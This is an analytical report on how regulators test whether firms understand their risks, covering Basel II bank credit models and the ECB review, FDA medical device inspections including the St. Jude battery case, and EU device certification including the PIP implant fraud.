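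The register covers loans of at least 1.5 million euros. For 2008 to 2012, the averages at these 45 banks were as follows:

| | Approved portfolios | Portfolios awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Borrowers who defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

These averages could differ because the portfolios contained different borrowers. Behn and colleagues therefore compared estimates for firms that borrowed from two of the banks in the same year, with one loan in an approved portfolio and the other not. German loan contracts commonly treat a borrower who defaults on one loan as in default on all of them, so both banks were estimating the same probability. The estimates were 22 to 29% lower in the approved portfolios, where they affected capital. The 22% comes from a version that also allows for some banks being more optimistic than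 others in a given year.

Banks understated PDs most where they had the most to gain from it. In the quarter of approved loans with the lowest PDs, borrowers defaulted about nine times as often as the banks had estimated, compared with 1.2 times in the quarter with the highest PDs. Banks with little capital to spare also reported lower PDs than better-capitalized banks did for the same firm in the same year.

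If the banks had used actual default rates, the capital requirement for the unsecured part of their approved loans would have risen by 34.7 billion euros, from 45.6 billion to 80.3 billion. This gap is a rougher figure than the 22 to 29%, because it compares forecasts with defaults in five particular years, which included a recession. Most of the gap, 24.4 billion euros, also comes from the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs. Some loans will be in that quarter because their PDs were underestimated by chance, so random error would produce part of the gap. But random error would also tend to make the highest PDs too high, and those were too low as well. The recession cannot explain the whole gap either, because the PDs in approved portfolios were too low in every year, including the recovery, while the same banks' PDs in the other portfolios were about right in 2008 and too high afterward.

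The banks do not seem to have cut the PDs of existing borrowers when a portfolio won approval. The problem was worse in new loans. Under the internal approach, PDs for loans made in the first year of Basel II understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009 than PDs for loans made the year before, and by about one point more in 2010. Loans under the standard approach had no such difference. The researchers suggest that banks may have left unfavorable "soft" information, such as doubts about a firm's managers, out of the models. Supervisors would find such omissions much harder to notice than a sudden cut to thousands of existing estimates.

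### What the interest rates suggest

Behn and colleagues found that banks charged the same firm one to two percentage points more interest, in the same year, when the loan was in an approved portfolio. On a loan of 10 million euros, that is 100,000 to 200,000 euros a year. The banks reported these loans as safer, and if they had believed this, they could have afforded to charge less. The loans also required less capital, which should have lowered rates further. The higher rates suggest that the banks knew more about the risk than they reported using their approved models.

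This is the most revealing result in the study, but it is based on the least data. The register did not record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from repayment patterns and the firms' total interest payments. They could do this for only a fraction of the loans, and the comparison within the same firm and year uses 1,677 observations, against 50,798 for the PDs. In a small sample where they could check, the inferred rates closely matched the actual ones. A bank may also charge more because its loan has worse terms or because the firm can't borrow elsewhere. The comparison accounts for the loan's size, its collateral and whether the bank is the firm's main lender, but not for every clause in the contract.

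If the inference is right, at least the staff who set prices at the German banks had some understanding of their borrowers' risk, but the banks did not put all of it into the estimates they gave to supervisors. At JPMorgan, by contrast, the reviewers apparently did not know about the error in their formula. An examiner who judged the German banks by their estimates would have underestimated both their understanding and the risk of their loans. Teaching such a bank about its models would not help much, because it lacks a reason to report what it already knows.

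The approved models were, however, slightly better than the models awaiting approval at ranking borrowers from safest to riskiest, so supervisors seem to have selected for one kind of understanding. But required capital depends on the default probabilities as well as the ranking, and a model can rank borrowers perfectly while getting every probability wrong. If three firms have true default probabilities of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, a model that estimates 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% ranks them correctly, but each estimate is a fifth of the true value.

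Behn and his co-authors connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular value. Before approval, a bank used its PD estimates mainly to decide whom to lend to and at what price, so errors lost it money. After approval, an estimate that was too low also reduced the capital the bank had to hold. Three years of good performance before approval were therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform afterward.

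### Other explanations

The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud and consider several less deliberate explanations, including the winner's curse. Suppose five banks make honest but imperfect estimates of a firm's PD, and the bank with the lowest estimate offers the best terms and wins the loan. The register then contains mostly estimates that were too optimistic, even though the five were right on average. This would fit the finding that new loans were worse than old ones, but it fits the interest rates poorly, since a bank that won business through optimism should have charged less than its rivals.

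Banks might instead have won early approval for the portfolios whose models happened to be too optimistic. But supervisors were looking for models that performed well, and this selection would have affected old loans as much as new ones. Banks may also have put forward models that were too optimistic about safe borrowers and too pessimistic about risky ones. Such a model would pass a check of its average and still reduce the capital a bank needed, because the capital formula is steepest for safe borrowers. But this can't be the full explanation, because the approved models also underestimated risk on average.

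Approval itself may have made the models worse by freezing them. A bank could change its interest rates whenever it learned something new, but if it overrode an approved model too often, the supervisor might ask it to revise the model. This matters for any law that ties an organization to a certified version of its system. Behn and colleagues argue that if freezing were the problem, more discretion should have helped, but loans under the advanced approach, which leaves more to the bank, had lower risk weights and higher losses than loans under the basic one. This is fairly weak evidence, because banks chose their own approach and the differences were mostly not statistically significant in the stricter tests. A better objection is that frozen models should overestimate risk in some cases and underestimate it in others, but these mostly underestimated it, which saved the banks capital.

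The approved portfolios had more defaults than the others in both the downturn and the recovery. This makes it less likely that their higher interest rates were extra compensation for loans that tend to default together in bad times, because the approved portfolios should then have done better than the others in good years.

Supervisors examined models one at a time, which made errors of this size easy to miss. If a model gives 1,000 borrowers a PD of 0.38%, it predicts about four defaults a year, while a PD of 0.49% predicts about five. Even if 0.38% were correct and defaults were independent, five or more borrowers would default in roughly one year out of three, so a supervisor who saw five defaults would have had almost no evidence that the PD was too low. The researchers could pool nearly 300,000 yearly observations from 45 banks. Supervisors may also have been too close to the banks,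 and the study does not rule this out.

### Which banks gained

The evidence on banks' size is clearer than the evidence on what they knew. The 45 adopting banks had average assets of 133 billion euros, about 100 times the average of the others. Building the models and getting them approved was expensive, and only a large bank could spread the cost over enough loans. Lending by the two groups had grown similarly before the reform, but afterward the adopting banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to the rest. Within the adopting banks, loans in approved portfolios grew about 8% more than other loans, which suggests lower capital requirements caused at least part of the increase.

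Basel II therefore selected for banks with the capacity to comply and gave them a cost advantage that came partly from PD estimates that were too low. Among the 45 banks, however, the larger ones understated PDs somewhat less than the smaller ones, so size does not explain which banks reported least accurately, although it determined which could use the internal approach. Some of the extra lending may have helped borrowers, but the study does not weigh this benefit against the greater risk of bank failures.

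### The European Central Bank's inspections

The European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014, and in 2016 it began to re-examine the models that national supervisors had approved. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports that in 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, inspectors recorded more than 5,800 deficiencies and classed about 30% of them as severe. When they investigated models for households and small businesses, they found at least one severe problem with estimates of the probability of default in 67% of investigations, and with estimates of losses after a default in 95%.

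The ECB followed up with 253 formal decisions, most of which limited how a bank could use a model, for example by changing a parameter. Together with the model changes it approved, these limits were expected to raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or 275 billion euros. At a capital requirement of 8%, banks would need about 22 billion euros more capital.

One reading is that supervisors had approved weak models for years. Each model had passed a supervisor's examination, and the banks were supposed to have validated it every year since. If the mistakes had been random, correcting them should have raised capital at some banks and lowered it at others, with little overall effect. The net rise of 12% suggests that the mistakes tended to leave banks with too little capital, as the German study also found.

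The other reading is that expert inspection worked. Inspectors went to the banks, examined their data and calculations, and could impose a higher figure until a bank fixed the problem. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, sometimes with limits, and could generally build adequate ones for lending to households and small businesses. The authorities were also partly at fault for some of the deficiencies, because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently or had never made them clear. A bank that followed its old supervisor's interpretation may have understood its model well.

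Both readings are probably right, but the 12% does not measure either precisely. Inspectors chose the most important credit models, so the result may not hold for the rest. They also added capital where they suspected an underestimate, but had no duty to remove it where a model was too cautious. Some banks had too few past defaults on loans to large companies to estimate their losses well. The extra capital for those loans reflects that uncertainty, and is not evidence that anyone has since come to understand the risk better.

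The ECB was more likely to make a bank change a calculation if the rules prescribed it, as with the default rate. When banks were free to design their own method, the ECB often asked them to document, analyze and justify it better. Comparing the banks' later estimates with later defaults would show whether they learned anything from that extra work.

### The output floor

Regulators have also limited how much the models can reduce banks' capital requirements. Under Basel III, an output floor prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. *Do Not Blame Basel* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CEPS, defends the floor on the ground that banks' risk weights differ by more than differences between their loans can explain.

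The German figures give a rough idea of what a floor can do. The unsecured part of the approved loans came to 1,003 billion euros, and the standard approach would have required capital equal to 8% of that. If all these loans had belonged to one bank with no other assets, a floor of 72.5% would have raised its required capital from 45.6 billion to 58.2 billion euros. This would have closed a little over a third of the 34.7 billion gap without anyone having to find out which models were wrong.

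The floor also applies regardless of whether a bank's model is accurate. In *Restoring Banking Competitiveness to Increase the EU's Financing Capacity* (2026), the French Banking Federation objects that the floor raises capital requirements even for low-risk loans, such as home mortgages. A bank already at the floor saves no capital by lowering its estimates further, so it has less reason to understate risk. It also has less reason to pay for a better model, unless the model helps it choose or price its loans. The floor should narrow large banks' advantage too, since small banks mostly use the standard approach.

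The EU has applied Basel III since January 2025 and is phasing in the output floor, with temporary relief for mortgages and for companies without a credit rating. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, put the average increase in risk-weighted assets at 8% by 2033. The European Commission plans to propose changes to the floor in the first quarter of 2027, according to its July policy paper, *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026). Banks will still be able to use internal models, according to a factsheet issued the same day (European Commission, 2026).

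National supervisors disagree about what those changes should be. *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the French supervisor wants to weaken the floor permanently and that its Finnish and Dutch counterparts are resisting. By December, a senior French supervisor was arguing that the ECB's review and later repairs to credit models had already dealt with the variation in risk weights (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). That may be true, but banks' estimates can agree with one another and still all be too low.

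## FDA inspections of medical device manufacturers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the factories that make medical devices. Researchers have compared the grades its inspectors gave factories with manufacturers' recalls of faulty devices. This is a rougher check than bank supervisors have for credit models, which they can compare with later defaults. The FDA has also studied how its rules affect manufacturers, and those it interviewed in 2011 said they often had to put compliance ahead of quality.

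### What the old rule required

The quality system rule that the FDA published in October 1996 stayed in force until February 2026 and covered most devices sold in the United States, including AI-enabled software. It required engineers to write down what a device had to do, turn that into specifications, verify that the design met the requirements, and validate that the finished device worked for its users. Validation included a risk analysis where appropriate. If nobody could fully check the result of a manufacturing step afterward, the firm had to validate that step beforehand. Sterilization is the usual example, because testing whether a sealed implant is sterile means opening it.

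Once a device was on sale, the firm had to record complaints and investigate possible failures. It also had to look for patterns in complaints, returned devices and factory defects, find the causes, fix them, and check that each fix worked and did not harm the device. The industry calls these duties CAPA, for corrective and preventive action.

A firm that did all this well would have much of the understanding a regulator could hope for. Verification compares what engineers expected with what the device does, risk analysis covers where it may fail, a complaint investigation traces a failure to its cause, and CAPA tests the fix. But the rule mostly required firms to "establish and maintain procedures" for these activities, and a firm can have a procedure without learning much from it.

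Inspectors followed a guide that the FDA (1999) had designed around their limited time. They worked "top-down", looking at a firm's procedures before particular problems. *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (Mullen and Baumhardt, 2026) reports that inspectors concentrated on management, design, production, and corrective and preventive action (CAPA). An inspector who found violations listed them on Form 483. The FDA then classified the inspection as no action, voluntary action (for problems too minor to justify regulatory action) or official action, which could lead to a warning letter.

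### A battery that ran down early

An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock to correct it. In some St. Jude Medical models, lithium clusters could form in the battery as the device charged for a shock and cause a short circuit. The battery might then run down within a day or a few weeks, leaving the patient unprotected. MassDevice's *FDA warns Abbott St. Jude Medical plant California* (2017) reports 841 cases of early depletion among 398,470 devices, or about one in 470.

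The company recalled the devices in October 2016, and the FDA inspected its plant in Sylmar, California, in February 2017. The resulting warning letter, FDA's *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.)* (2017), contains enough dates to trace how the company handled the defect under its procedures.

On July 1, 2011, surgeons removed a device whose battery had run down early. St. Jude finished analyzing the device that September and recorded evidence of lithium clusters. The procedure had worked up to that point by giving the company a physical clue to the cause, but St. Jude did not add lithium clusters to the hazards in its risk management process.

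The FDA read 42 of St. Jude's analysis reports from 2011 to 2014. Even when the battery's supplier had provided evidence of a lithium short circuit, St. Jude repeatedly concluded that the cause "could not be determined." It later classed these cases as "unconfirmed." That conclusion was enough to close a complaint file, because someone had examined the device and recorded a finding. It may have been defensible for a single battery, since finding lithium clusters in a dead battery does not prove that the clusters drained it.

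The verdicts did more damage when St. Jude used them to estimate risk. Its CAPA procedure scaled the response to a problem's severity, probability and ease of detection, but the company counted only confirmed cases when estimating probability. If a manufacturer has 40 unconfirmed cases, each with a 50% chance of being a short circuit, its best estimate is about 20 short circuits, but counting only confirmed cases gives zero. The FDA concluded that St. Jude's underestimate had delayed its CAPA investigation until December 18, 2013, more than two years after the September 2011 analysis.

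The title of that investigation mentioned lithium clusters, so some of the staff evidently understood the defect by then. In August 2014, when St. Jude analyzed the device from the first death related to the problem, it again had evidence from the supplier but again recorded that the cause could not be determined. In November, its managers and medical advisers heard two presentations stating that lithium clusters had directly caused no deaths or serious injuries, and neither mentioned the August case. The company kept distributing devices with this battery until October 2016. After the recall began, doctors implanted seven of the recalled devices that its sales representatives still held.

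St. Jude learned from its complaint procedure when someone opened up a battery, but it lost much of that knowledge each time staff had to summarize it as a category, a probability or a slide. An inspector who checked only that each complaint had a completed investigation would have found little wrong. The FDA found the problem by comparing the company's conclusions with the supplier's evidence, which takes longer and requires some knowledge of batteries. Its inspectors already knew where to look because of the recall.

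The same inspection shows that an expert reader can learn much from documents alone. St. Jude also made a home monitor that was supposed to open its network ports only to authorized equipment. The company tested that the ports opened for authorized equipment but not that they stayed closed to anything else. The FDA noticed the omission in the written test procedures.

### The FDA's own study of its rules

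The FDA had doubted the value of this system for some years. In October 2011, it published "Understanding Barriers to Medical Device Quality". Newberger (2011) summarized and criticized the report in *FDA Issues Report on Medical Device Quality*. The agency had interviewed quality experts inside and outside the FDA and conducted blinded interviews with people in the industry. It had also searched press reports, articles, conferences and its own databases of recalls and adverse events (injuries, deaths and malfunctions that a device may have caused).

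Manufacturers told the FDA that they often had to prioritize compliance over quality, because a lapse in compliance was more likely to bring a Form 483 or a warning letter. They complained that inspectors interpreted the rules inconsistently. They also said that the FDA discouraged safety improvements, since a firm that made a device safer might have to recall the version already in use. Because buyers had little information about the quality of competing devices, the market rewarded low prices and fast innovation instead of quality.

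Another cause may have been the deadline for answering a Form 483, which from 2009 was 15 working days. Citeline's *Root Cause Analysis A Key Element Of FDA’s ‘Case For Quality’* quotes Steven Silverman, then head of compliance at the FDA's device center, who worried that firms were rushing to fix each item on the form without looking for the underlying causes. An inspection can thus leave a firm with less time to understand its product.

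The study's statistics are weak. Reports of serious adverse events had grown 8% a year faster than the industry since 2001, but as Newberger points out, the FDA did not adjust for the number of devices in use, and firms may have become more careful about reporting. The interviews may be biased because regulated firms have an interest in blaming the regulator. FDAnews' *Industry* (2011) reported that virtually all the manufacturers surveyed held the FDA partly responsible for poor devices.

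The FDA's own records gave some support to the complaint that inspections were not teaching firms much. Silverman (2014), in *Update on FDA Medical Device Quality Initiatives*, told manufacturers that inspectors were finding many of the same problems "year after year". The FDA gave its worst grade to 225 inspections in 2005 and 260 in 2013. These totals also depend on how many plants the FDA visited and how strict it was, so they do not measure quality.

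### Appraisals instead of inspections

The FDA responded with the Case for Quality, which treated compliance as a minimum and encouraged firms to go beyond it. Its most ambitious part was a pilot that began in January 2018 with the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a group that includes the FDA, manufacturers, patient groups and insurers. A factory with a good inspection record could pay outside appraisers to assess its maturity, meaning how consistently it planned, measured and improved its work. In return, the FDA skipped routine inspections of the factory and sped up its reviews of manufacturing changes there.

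The appraisers mostly interviewed the people who did the work and watched them do it. MDIC's *Case for Quality Voluntary Manufacturing and Product Quality Pilot Program Results* explains that the FDA had heard from other industries that when a maturity level becomes a requirement, firms produce documents for the appraisal and adopt practices they can't sustain. The pilot therefore required no particular score, and the FDA did not give firms the questions in advance, which is a sensible defense against coaching.

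By June 2019, 46 sites were taking part. Of 236 people who answered a survey after an appraisal, 85% said the method had direct value for product quality. The FDA reported that quality performance improved by 11 to 46% over a year, and one site quadrupled its production capacity.

These results are hard to interpret. The sites had volunteered and already had good records, and there was no control group. The firms reported most of the gains themselves. Only 11 appraisals were one-year follow-ups, and by then firms had often dropped practices they were already good at and chosen others they wanted to improve. Practices with unusually low first scores also tend to score higher the next time by chance. Some of the benefits had little to do with learning. MDIC calculated that 882 high-risk patients got treatment because firms could make changes 21 days sooner, but the time was saved by faster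 FDA reviews.

Appraisers in the pilot found that firms' CAPA systems focused more on demonstrating compliance than on solving problems. They inferred this from low scores for leadership and continuous improvement, so the finding is partly interpretation. But the sites were in good standing with the FDA, and the finding matches what manufacturers had said in 2011.

The firms' choice of statistics supports the same conclusion. When the FDA asked for the measures they used to monitor quality, they first sent figures such as the percentage of corrective and preventive actions (CAPAs) completed on schedule. After the appraisers asked for measures tied to safety, effectiveness, reliability and availability, firms sent scrap rates and the share of products that passed inspection the first time. Like the German banks, some of these manufacturers probably knew more than they first reported. But the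 banks could save capital by reporting less, while the manufacturers seem only to have misjudged what the regulator wanted.

The FDA also became less inclined to punish. FDA Law Blog's *Medical Device Enforcement and Quality Report* (2018) puts the number of FDA warning letters to device companies at 213 in fiscal year 2012 and 32 in 2018, and notes that the agency was dealing with violators more interactively. The drop is therefore poor evidence that factories had improved. In 2023, the FDA issued final guidance for a permanent version of the pilot, described in its *Voluntary Improvement Program* (2023).

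### The cost to small manufacturers

Firms in the pilot put the cost of an FDA inspection or a comparable international audit at $140,000 to $350,000, and the cost of an appraisal at less than $80,000. A $140,000 inspection would cost 7% of annual sales for a firm that sells $2 million of devices a year, and 0.014% for a firm that sells $1 billion. The real gap is probably smaller because a small plant has less to inspect, but some of the work of preparing for an inspection is the same for a plant of any size.

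The cost of even the cheaper appraisal concerned small manufacturers. The pilot introduced lower fees for them, and large firms lent trained staff to small firms' appraisals for free. Small manufacturers' scores did not differ significantly from those of larger firms except in measuring performance, where MDIC suggests that large firms may simply need more elaborate systems. Only six of the 46 sites belonged to small manufacturers, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Still, it gives no reason to think that the firms best able to afford compliance were also the best at making devices. These figures also do not establish that inspections drove small manufacturers out of the market.

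### Whether inspection grades predict recalls

A good inspection grade could reflect a good factory or just good paperwork. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) used recalls to test this in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) reports that their sample included 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants. The data cover 2000 to 2006.

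The researchers used a Cox proportional hazards model, a method that medical researchers often use to study survival. The hazard is the rate at which recalls occur at a given moment. For a plant with characteristics *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the model is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …).

Here *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline hazard that can rise or fall in any pattern over time, and each coefficient *b* measures how a characteristic changes the hazard. For example, a coefficient of 0.19 multiplies the hazard by e^0.19, or about 1.21, an increase of 21%. Because a plant can have many recalls, Ball and colleagues used a version of the model for recurrent events. They adjusted for a plant's recent recalls, its number of products, the risk class of its devices and other differences. They also included the grade multiplied by the number of times the inspector had visited the plant, to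 test whether grades become more or less informative as the inspector gets to know the plant.

*UI study* (Anderson, 2017) found that grades from a new inspector did predict recalls. The hazard of a recall was 31% lower after a good grade than after a bad one, but this relationship had disappeared by the same inspector's second visit. Regardless of the grade, the hazard was 21% higher after an inspector's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. The 57% figure is the least certain because the sample contains only 171 third visits, compared with 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits.

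The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* shows no sign that inspectors give the worst grade less often on repeat visits, as we would expect if leniency were the explanation. Siemsen has suggested that familiarity lets the plant relax its standards. An inspector may also look at the same things each time, and the plant may learn what they are, which would make the grade uninformative.

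A result in the appendix suggests that an inspector's familiarity with a plant is not itself the problem. In 73% of repeat visits, the inspector had also made the previous inspection, and these visits were associated with more recalls. When somebody else had inspected the plant in between, each earlier visit by the returning inspector was associated with about a 40% lower hazard of recall. This estimate relies on only 423 inspections, but it would fit with an inspector's knowledge being useful as long as other people inspect the plant too.

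The FDA did not assign inspectors at random. Repeat visits were more common at plants making the highest-risk devices. The researchers accounted for this, but the agency may have had other concerns about some plants, and the data do not record those concerns. Recalls are also an imperfect measure. Ball chose them because they are hard to manipulate, but manufacturers told the FDA in 2011 that fear of a recall could stop them from making a device safer. An inspector who knew a plant well might also cause more recalls by finding more faults, though in that case the grades should have remained informative.

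The researchers estimate that, if familiarity does cause the extra recalls, never sending an inspector to the same plant twice would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%. The additional travel would cost the FDA $800,000 a year, or $8,000 per recall avoided.

The study is good evidence that inspectors could tell better factories from worse ones under the old rule. It does not establish that inspections improved the factories, since it did not compare inspected factories with uninspected ones. It also suggests that regulators should consider who does the inspecting as well as what they inspect. This is a concern for any system in which the same assessor returns every year, including European device certification.

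### The rule since February 2026

On February 2, 2026, the FDA replaced the 1996 rule with one that adopts ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device quality management. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) calls the old and new requirements substantially similar. Firms with an ISO 13485 certificate must still undergo FDA inspections. The larger changes are in which records inspectors may read and how they choose what to look at.

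Inspectors can now read a firm's internal audits, supplier audits and management review reports, which the old rule exempted from inspection. Inspectors evidently learned what St. Jude's managers had heard in November 2014 despite that exemption, but they did so after a recall. Under the new rule, an inspector on an ordinary visit can compare a management review report of no deaths with the complaint files.

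It is not yet clear how often inspectors will open these files. The FDA (2026) said in a public briefing that it expects inspectors to cover these subjects in baseline and pre-approval inspections, and in other inspections when relevant. RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* reports more narrowly that inspectors need a reason to open the files, such as violations in risk management.

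FDA access may also make the records less useful. Mullen and Baumhardt wonder whether firms will put less detail in their internal audits now that the FDA can read them. Coglianese and Lazer's model supports this concern, because a firm has less reason to look for faults if finding them can lead to a penalty. But many manufacturers already show these records to foreign regulators and ISO auditors, so the records may not change much.

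Under the new inspection program, inspectors begin with the firm's analysis of how its device could hurt someone, and use it to decide what else to examine. They cover at least part of each of six areas, which now include purchasing and changes to products and processes. They interview staff and watch them work, as before. They choose records that seem relevant to the risks instead of drawing a statistical sample. This should help a good inspector find serious problems faster, but a random sample can reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for.

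Starting from the firm's risk analysis has a similar weakness. St. Jude's analysis left out lithium clusters, so an inspector who relied on it would have had no reason to ask about them. The program partly makes up for this by having inspectors read reports of injuries, complaints and recalls of similar products before they arrive.

The early results look much like the old ones. The FDA Group's *QMSR Inspections* (2026), from a consultancy that prepares firms for inspection, reports that the agency had completed just over 100 inspections by May. Risk management was the most common subject of violations, and an FDA official said that the agency was largely citing the same problems as before in a different order. This casts some doubt on the 2018 pilot's decision to leave risk management out of its appraisals, which was made partly because sites with good inspection records were thought to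 have it under control.

The new program moves inspection some way toward testing understanding. The FDA said in its briefing that a quiz may not be enough to show that training for high-risk work was effective, and that a firm may need to have staff demonstrate the task. A firm can also get the worst grade for failing to consider complaints and other feedback when it updates its risk analysis. That criterion would have covered much of what went wrong at St. Jude. But the program does not require inspectors to compare a firm's predicted failure rate with the number of devices that failed, although both figures will often be in the firm's files.

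## European medical device certificates and the PIP implant fraud

In the European Union, private organizations called notified bodies do most of the checking before a medical device goes on sale. Manufacturers choose and pay these bodies, whereas the FDA's inspectors work for the government. A manufacturer with a certificate from a notified body can put the CE mark on its device and sell it throughout the EU. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, stayed certified for years while it filled implants with silicone made for industrial use. The EU later tightened its rules, so European devices are a useful test of whether stricter certification favors large firms.

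### How a device earns the CE mark

Under the Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017, a manufacturer assigns its device to one of four risk classes. Simple bandages are in class I and breast implants in class III, with IIa and IIb in between. Makers of most class I devices declare conformity themselves, but makers of other devices need a certificate from a notified body. Most medical software was in class I under the older rules, but the 2017 regulation moved most diagnostic software, including AI, into the higher classes.

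The manufacturer then compiles a technical file with the design, materials, risk analysis, test results and clinical evidence. The notified body reviews the files of all class III devices and most class IIb implants, but only a sample of the files for other devices. It also audits the manufacturer's quality management system, which usually follows ISO 13485, before issuing the certificate and periodically afterwards.

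| Step | What the notified body examines |
|---|---|
| Technical file review | Documents, including the manufacturer's own test reports. The body can also require new tests. |
| Quality system audit | Procedures, records and the plant |
| Surveillance, at least once a year | The same again. For class III devices, also key materials, and where appropriate whether the amounts bought match the number of devices made. |
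| Unannounced audit, at least every five years | The plant and a sample of devices |

A manufacturer can instead choose a route in which the notified body tests a specimen of the device or checks finished products. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a survey of all notified bodies for the European Commission, counted 18,010 certificates under the regulation by the end of February 2026. Only 18 of them came from these two routes. The rest came from reviews of files and quality systems, so a buyer usually can't assume from a CE mark that an outsider has tested the device.

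### How PIP kept its certificate

PIP operated under a 1993 directive that allowed unannounced visits but did not require them. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, approved PIP's quality system and the design file for its implants. According to the file, the implants contained a medical gel from NuSil, an American supplier. PIP bought some of this gel but filled many implants with its own cheaper mixture of industrial silicones.

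TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, all announced, according to the German courts that later heard a patient's claim. The auditors did not examine PIP's business records or have any implants tested. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, told French police that TÜV gave about ten days' notice and that his staff used the time to hide the documents about the homemade gel and remove the containers, so the auditors saw a factory that matched its file.

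In 2000, the FDA inspected the same plant, which was exporting saline-filled implants to the United States, and sent PIP a warning letter about manufacturing violations. Saline implants contain no silicone gel, so the letter did not expose the fraud, but it could have given a European auditor a reason to examine PIP more closely. French inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then PIP had sold implants for about 300,000 women or more worldwide. A British government review in 2012 concluded that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

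Mas and his staff knew what was in the implants, where it came from and how it differed from the file, but the certificate did not reveal this. It is less clear that they could predict how often the implants would rupture, since Mas went on insisting that the gel was safe. Like the German banks that seem to have charged for risks they left out of their estimates, PIP had no reason to tell its assessor the truth.

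Testing an implant could have caught the fraud, but checking the firm's invoices might have caught it too. For example, a factory that makes 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If invoices from the approved supplier add up to only 8 tonnes, the other 22 came from somewhere else. An auditor can do this calculation in an afternoon without a laboratory. Invoices can be forged, but the supplier keeps copies that an auditor can compare them with, whereas a quality manual is written mainly for the assessor and nobody outside the firm has another version to check it against.

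### What the courts expected of the auditor

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, made much the same argument in court. According to Brick Court Chambers, the London barristers' chambers, she sought 40,000 euros from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using an approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court whether the directive gave a notified body for a class III device a general duty to examine devices and business records and to visit unannounced, or at least a duty to do so when there was due cause (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland*).

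In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no such general duty, but that a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take the necessary steps to find out. But an auditor who never looks at invoices or devices is unlikely to come across such evidence, particularly when the firm has ten days to hide it. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year.

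French civil courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest court overturned that decision in 2018. In May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. French courts could reach a different result from German courts because the EU court had left the conditions of liability to national law.

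Meanwhile, in 2013, the European Commission had recommended that notified bodies carry out unannounced audits and check that manufacturers' purchases of critical materials were consistent with their output. It noted that there was no established practice for unannounced audits. The 2017 regulation made these audits compulsory, along with the materials check for class III devices. Both measures suit PIP's fraud, but they will work less well for a product whose defects don't come from a purchased material. Software, for example, has no raw material to check, so an auditor would have to run it on cases the manufacturer had not seen.

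### Certification under the 2017 regulation

The regulation has applied since May 2021. Besides the new audits, it requires more clinical evidence and made every notified body reapply for authorization. The EU has repeatedly extended the deadlines, so manufacturers may keep selling many devices under old certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class.

The official survey has the most complete data on the wait for a certificate, which notified bodies measure from the day they sign a contract with the manufacturer. When a device needed both a quality system certificate and a product certificate, 51% of the bodies that had issued them took 13 to 18 months, 31% took 19 to 24 months and 10% took longer. The number of bodies authorized for medical devices, diagnostic tests or both rose from 39 in March 2023 to 53 in February 2026, but this had not obviously shortened the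 wait. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, which summarizes the edition published in August 2025, reports that 36% of bodies then issued a quality system certificate within 6 to 12 months, compared with 30% in February 2026. These percentages count each body equally, however many applications it handles, so a change of this size may mean little.

The survey also counted 32,898 applications, almost 15,000 more than certificates. The gap doesn't show how many devices are awaiting certification, because it includes applications that manufacturers withdrew or notified bodies refused, and some applications lead to more than one certificate. Nearly 10,000 of the applications were for changes to existing certificates. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the notified bodies' trade association, counted 13,953 certificates by the end of 2025 at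 41 of the 52 bodies then authorized. Team-NB puts its members' share of all certificates at 81%, which would imply a total of about 17,200, fairly close to the official count.

Notified bodies had refused only 989 applications, about 3%. Of the 524 reasons they gave for refusals, 156 were that the device was outside the body's own authorization and 131 were that the application was incomplete. Another 128 concerned a wrong classification, the wrong procedure or a lack of staff at the notified body. Some of the remaining 109 were unmet requirements or unresolved faults. Refusal therefore does little to separate firms that understand their devices from firms that do not. If the regulation selects for understanding at all, it does so mainly through firms that never apply, give up, or drop a product.

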